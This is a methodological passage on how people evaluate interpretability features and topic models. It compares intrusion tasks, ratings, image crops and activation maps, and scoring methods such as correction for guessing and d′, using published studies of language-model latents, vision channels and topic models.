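Here $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ are the embeddings of $N$ exemplars, $\mathbf{e}_i^-$ are those of $N$ non-activating passages, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers compute the corresponding value for a non-activating passage by exchanging the two groups. They combine these values into an AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

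As in the intrusion task, exemplars from stronger deciles were easier to tell from non-activating passages than those from weaker deciles. Paulo and Belrose also used the method to tell one activation decile from another. Those scores were close to 0.5 even for deciles that were far apart, except when one was the strongest decile, where they were 0.64 to 0.70. Across the 56 latents, the method's scores correlated with human intrusion scores at 0.48, compared with 0.84 when a language model did the intrusion task.

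Paulo and Belrose think the main weakness is that the embedding model gives little weight to the activating tokens. These tokens are marked with pairs of angle brackets, and an ordinary embedding model is unlikely to interpret the brackets as marks. It therefore compares whole passages, which may have little in common when a latent responds to one word. The embedding model is also far smaller than the language models in the intrusion task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. Giving the same judge the same trials with the marks removed would isolate it better.

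### Crops, whole images and activation maps

Similar choices arise with images. A crop shows only the part of a picture around the strongest activation, much like a short window of text. An activation map shows how strongly a channel responds at each position and serves the same purpose as marks on text.

Suppose a channel responds to a ball only when there is grass around it. Close crops show only the balls. Whole photographs show the grass, but they also show players, crowds and goalposts, so a judge might conclude that the channel responds to football matches. A map over the whole photograph would show where the response is strongest, but the judge would still have to work out that the grass matters.

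Borowski and colleagues ranked photographs by average activation. A small object that produces a very strong response can have the same average as a texture that produces a modest response everywhere. People who see only the photographs can't tell from a single example which case they are looking at.

Activation maps would cause the same problem as marks in an intrusion trial. The intruder's real map for the channel would be dim, which would reveal the answer. Scaling every map to the same maximum brightness would hide the difference in strength but could put the bright spots in odd places. Copying a map from another exemplar, as the protein researchers did with their marks, would make the shape and position of the bright area less of a clue.

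In Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE method, the network processed each image patch by itself, so people who looked at a patch saw everything that the activation depended on, whereas a text window can leave some of it out. Those people scored higher than the people who chose between whole photographs in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, but the two tasks differed too much to show that crops are better. Neither study showed people the same images both whole and cropped, so neither measured the effect of context alone.

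## Comparing scores from different formats

In Paulo and Belrose's intrusion trials, people picked the odd one out of five passages 65% of the time. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, people who had seen synthetic images picked the right one of two photographs 82% of the time. These scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 20% in the first task and 50% in the second.

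### Correcting for guessing

The simplest correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. For accuracy $p$ in a task with $k$ options, the corrected score is

$$\frac{p-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Correcting for chance gives $(0.65-0.20)/0.80 = 0.56$ for the passages and $(0.82-0.50)/0.50 = 0.64$ for the photographs, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 8. We get the same 64% for the photographs if we assume that people either know the answer or guess, because the formula is based on that assumption for any number of options.

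Correcting for chance can also reverse the order of two results. When the exemplars came from the highest activation deciles, people found 78% of the intruders, which is below the 82% for synthetic images. After correction, the intruder score is 0.73 and the synthetic image score is 0.64. The highest deciles are probably the fairer comparison, since Borowski and colleagues also took their photographs from the extremes of the activation range.

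The formula doesn't account for partial knowledge. Suppose a judge can always rule out three of the five passages but can't decide between the other two. She will be right half the time and get a corrected score of 0.375, as if she knew the answer in three trials out of eight, even though she never knew it.

### Measuring sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which treats choices as comparisons between noisy impressions, handles partial knowledge better. In this theory, each photograph gives the judge an impression of how well it fits the feature. The impressions vary at random around an average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is higher for photographs that activate the feature. The distance between the two averages is d′ ("d prime"). A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the two kinds of photograph apart.

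With two options, the judge picks the photograph that gives the stronger impression. The difference between two noisy impressions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, which leads to

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(p)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For 82%, $z$ is 0.915 and d′ is about 1.29. People scored 92% with photographs as references, which gives a d′ of 1.99.

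With more options, the right item has to beat all the others at once. If $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ the share of it below a given point, the accuracy is

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

A judge with a d′ of 1.29 would score only about 59% with five options, although neither the judge nor the items have changed. The table applies both methods to the same four results.

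| Result | Options | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | d′, if the judge knows what to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, all deciles | 5 | 65% | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| Passages, highest deciles | 5 | 78% | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| Photographs, synthetic references | 2 | 82% | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| Photographs, photographs as references | 2 | 92% | 0.84 | 1.99 |

The two methods rank the original results differently. The 65% score is worse than the 82% score after correction for guessing, but it corresponds to a higher d′.

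### Why the odd one out needs another model

The d′ values for passages are only lower limits, because the formula assumes that the judge knows which property to compare. This is roughly true in the photograph task, since the references show what a strongly activating image looks like. An intrusion judge, however, isn't shown which passages are the exemplars. If four sentences mention citrus fruit and one mentions tax, a judge told to look for citrus only has to check each sentence for it, but a judge who hasn't been told has to work out which of many differences matters, and might pick the only sentence in the present tense.

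A simple model of a judge who only looks for the odd one out assumes that she finds the two items that seem most alike and picks the remaining one. For three items, we can calculate her accuracy exactly. With a d′ of 1.29, she would be right 47% of the time, compared with 71% for a judge who knows the property and 33% for guessing. Corrected for guessing, the two judges' scores are 0.20 and 0.57, so the correction doesn't make the two tasks comparable.

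With five items, the loss depends on the judge's decision rule and on how much the exemplars vary in ways unrelated to the feature. We would have to choose a rule and simulate it to convert 65% into a d′, and a different rule would give a different d′.

Averaging d′ across features also causes problems. Suppose people score 98% on one feature and 50% on another in a two-option task. Their average accuracy of 74% corresponds to a d′ of 0.91, but the average of the two separate d′ values is 1.45. A perfect score gives an infinite d′, and perfect scores are common when each feature gets only 10 to 20 trials. The correction for guessing has neither problem, because it only shifts and stretches the accuracy scale.

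Neither the corrected score nor d′ removes the effect of the distractors. A judge who recognizes that the exemplars are fruit, but not that they are citrus, gets a corrected score of 1 against random distractors and 0 against other fruit. Her d′ would change just as drastically, because it measures how well she can tell the exemplars from the distractors the researcher chose.

Ratings have no chance level, so neither method applies to them. We can still compare them with other formats by scoring the same items in both and checking whether the items rank in the same order. The best evidence of this kind comes from topic models.

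### The same topics, rated and put through intrusion

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, added ratings to the intrusion data of Chang and colleagues. They removed the intruders from 900 newspaper topics and 876 Wikipedia topics, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to grade each topic on a three-point scale, averaging 8.4 grades per topic. They then compared the grades with the share of people who had found the intruder.

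| What they compared | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for nine topic models | 0.900 | 0.915 |
| Scores for individual topics | 0.665 | 0.641 |

Both tasks rank whole topic models in nearly the same order, but with only nine points, an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.98. The two tasks give clearly different results for single topics.

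Some of the disagreement is noise, because eight people are too few to measure a topic's score precisely. When Lau and colleagues collected more answers for 600 topics and split the judges at random into two groups, the two groups' intrusion scores correlated at 0.735 for Wikipedia and 0.770 for news. A single person's grade correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.624 and 0.634, respectively. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the two tasks would correlate at about 0.8 to 0.85 for single topics if each had unlimited judges. The remaining difference comes from the tasks themselves.

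Lau and colleagues examined Wikipedia topics whose scores differed most between the two tasks. The lists below include the intruder, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Words | Rating | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|
| business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| song, actor, clown, play, role, theatre | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| census, ethnic, female, male, population, village | 0.92 | 0.25 |
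| composer, singer, jazz, music, opera, piano | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| digital, clown, friend, love, mother, wife | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Judges picked "loch" and "clown" as the intruders in the first two lists. Lau and colleagues explain that judges in the intrusion task tend to pick a topic's own outlying word, though that word hardly lowers the topic's rating. "Taxis" causes this problem in the politics topic, and a feature with a rare second meaning would have it too.

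In the next two lists, the planted words were "village" and "singer". They fit so well that many people missed them, although raters judged the topics excellent. Both words were accidental near distractors.

The last two topics made little sense to the raters, but everybody found the intruder because it was so unlike the other words. Random intruders could inflate the scores of incoherent latents in the same way, since a judge can reject one passage without seeing what the others have in common.

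### When the two tasks favour different models

Lau and colleagues' nine averages suggest that either intrusion or rating can be used to choose between topic models. Hoyle and colleagues got a different result in 2021, when they ran both tasks on 50 topics from each of three models, for each of two text collections. A neural model called D-VAE did better on intrusion, but latent Dirichlet allocation got higher ratings. They conclude that the problems with evaluating topic models may extend to the human tasks as well as the automatic measures.

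Unfamiliar words are one reason for the disagreement. D-VAE produced the topic "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst, dec", made up of abbreviations from company earnings reports. Its average rating was only 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 3, but 77% of judges found the intruder. A person who doesn't know what "otc" and "outst" mean can still see that an ordinary word doesn't belong among them. Ratings of D-VAE's topics also rose substantially when Hoyle and colleagues dropped answers from people who didn't know the words.

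Another D-VAE topic did much better than the earnings reports on ratings but much worse on intrusion. Its words were "condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed". Its average rating was 2.60, but only 23% of judges found its intruder. The words come from death notices in the *New York Times*, where a company's board often expresses its sympathy. Raters could overlook "board_of_directors" because the other words were so obviously about mourning, but many intrusion judges probably clicked on it.

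Hoyle and colleagues picked these topics because the human scores disagreed with an automatic measure, so the topics don't show how often ratings and intrusion scores conflict. They do show that a low intrusion score and a low rating can have different causes.

The rule for choosing intruders can also matter. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, compared three ways of choosing the words that represent a topic. The first was the usual list of the topic's most probable words under latent Dirichlet allocation. The second re-ranked the same model's words to favour those that are both frequent in the topic and rare in other topics. The third applied that ranking to their own new model. They fitted models with 10, 25, 50 and 100 topics and recruited 400 Mechanical Turk users per model size for each task.

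Lists from the paper's own model scored higher than the usual lists on both tasks. People found the intruders in the model's lists 70% to 80% of the time and rated the lists about 2.6 out of 3 on average, regardless of the number of topics. For the usual lists, intruder detection fell from about 50% to 40% as the number of topics rose to 100, and ratings fell too.

The intrusion and rating tasks gave different results for the re-ranked lists. Re-ranking made intruders easier to find in the smaller models, but at most model sizes the re-ranked lists' ratings were indistinguishable from those of the usual lists. With 100 topics, the re-ranked lists had the lowest ratings of all, below 2, although their intrusion scores were nearly the same as those of the usual lists.

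A likely reason is that words recur across topics. With 100 topics, only 52% of the words in the usual five-word lists were unique, compared with 97% after re-ranking. Airoldi and Bischof drew each intruder from the top twenty words of another topic, so a word that many topics share could easily fit the list it was added to. Re-ranking removes the shared words, which makes the intruder easier to spot even if the other five words go together no better than before. It can also promote rare words, which may be why people rated the largest model's lists so badly. Unlike a rating, an intrusion score therefore partly measures how much a topic overlaps with others.

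### One topic or two

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, designed a separate task, topic word mixing, to measure overlap between topics. People see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. The mixed sets combine the top four words from each of two topics that are close in meaning. Half the words in every set are in bold, so that people don't have to sort them into groups themselves.

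The researchers gave this task to five philosophy students and word intrusion to five others. The topics came from 18 models of 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. There were six kinds of model, each fitted with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics.

| Kind of model | Intruder found | Mixing task (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.900 | Close to three others, all below 0.746 |
| Top2Vec | 0.693 (lowest) | 0.800 (highest) |

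Top2Vec had the lowest score on intrusion (0.693, with five options) and the highest on mixing (an F1 of 0.800, with two options). Correcting for guessing makes these scores almost equal, at 0.62 for intrusion and 0.60 for mixing if we treat F1 as an accuracy. A corrected score is therefore hard to interpret without other scores from the same task.

The students agreed with each other more on intrusion than on mixing, with kappas of 0.688 and 0.270 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The confidence intervals for individual models are also wide, so Prouteau and colleagues avoid firm conclusions about which model is best. The contrast between the tasks still makes sense, because four words that don't go together perfectly can be easy to tell from another topic's four words.

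Interpretability researchers could use the mixing task on polysemantic features. They would show people a set of passages that all activate one feature, or a set split evenly between that feature and another, and ask whether the passages came from one feature or two. If people often answered "two" for passages from a single feature, that feature would probably have two meanings. An intrusion trial with many exemplars can miss this, because each meaning has enough passages to form its own group.

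Automatic measures also differed from the students' results. Top2Vec had the highest score on a standard coherence statistic, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the students found its intruders least often. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and did best on intrusion. A statistic that counts how often words occur together can't replace the human task for these texts.

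Prouteau and colleagues also tried to adjust for the difficulty of the intruders, which correction for guessing and d′ do not account for. They used word embeddings to measure how similar each intruder was in meaning to the topic's top words. Accuracy fell slightly as similarity rose, with a correlation of −0.145, or about 2% of the variation between trials. Removing this trend lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 points but did not change the order of the six kinds of model.

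That correlation probably understates how much a near distractor can affect judgments. The researchers chose intruders that were improbable in the topic, so few can have been very close to it. Different topics also had different intruders, and some topics are hard to recognise with any intruder, which hides some of the effect.

### The same answers, scored two ways

The same trials and answers can produce opposite rankings, depending on how they are scored. Bhatia and colleagues scored their topic intrusion data in two ways, one of which was the fraction of people who found the topic that didn't belong to a document. By that measure, their deliberately crude model did far worse than latent Dirichlet allocation on news articles.

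The other score was topic log odds, which Chang and colleagues had proposed for this task. It is the log probability the model gave to the true intruder minus the log probability it gave to the topic the judge chose. A correct choice scores 0, and a wrong choice scores lower the more strongly the model had assigned the chosen topic to the document. The crude model scored highest, at −0.12, compared with −0.78 for latent Dirichlet allocation.

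The crude model gives all topics nearly the same probability, so a wrong choice barely lowers the score, and even random answers would score close to zero. Any score that weights a judge's mistakes by the model's own numbers has this weakness. Weighting intrusion errors by a feature's activations, for example, would give high scores to features whose activations barely vary.

Bhatia and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 0 to 3, how well each model's top topic fitted a document. For news articles, the ratings put the five models in the same order as the intrusion accuracies, with latent Dirichlet allocation at 1.26 and the crude model at 0.41. For the British texts, the crude model came third on intrusion but fourth on ratings, swapping places with another model. The two tasks used different documents, so their results can be compared by model but not by document.

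### Accuracy and the feeling of understanding

In a study by Borowski and colleagues, participants predicted the activations of network features well with synthetic images, but on average rated such images roughly neutral for intuitiveness.

The intuitiveness ratings are only loosely comparable with the prediction scores because they cover three channels, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer, and none of these was in the prediction task. The average rating also hides large differences between people, some of whom found images intuitive that others found baffling. After the main trials in the second experiment, participants rated the three channels again, and the ratings rose significantly for only one.

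To give a high rating, a person has to feel that the synthetic images explain a whole set of photographs, whereas choosing correctly only requires finding one photograph a better match than the other, for which a clue of colour or texture may be enough. People also saw the right answer after each prediction, and lay participants said this helped them learn new strategies. The rating trials gave no feedback and left out the weakly activating images, which some people had found crucial for their predictions.

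Confidence ratings give a closer comparison because people gave one with every choice. People were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. We can't conclude from this whether confidence would identify the channels people understand best.

Across the 56 language-model latents that Paulo and Belrose tested, human intrusion scores agreed more closely with a model judge's intrusion scores than with its fuzzing or detection scores. Changing the format apparently affected scores more than replacing the human judge with a model. But fuzzing and detection also depend on a written explanation, so a poor explanation could account for part of the lower agreement. Having people do all three tasks, plus ratings and forced choices, on the same latents would show how much of the difference comes from the format alone.
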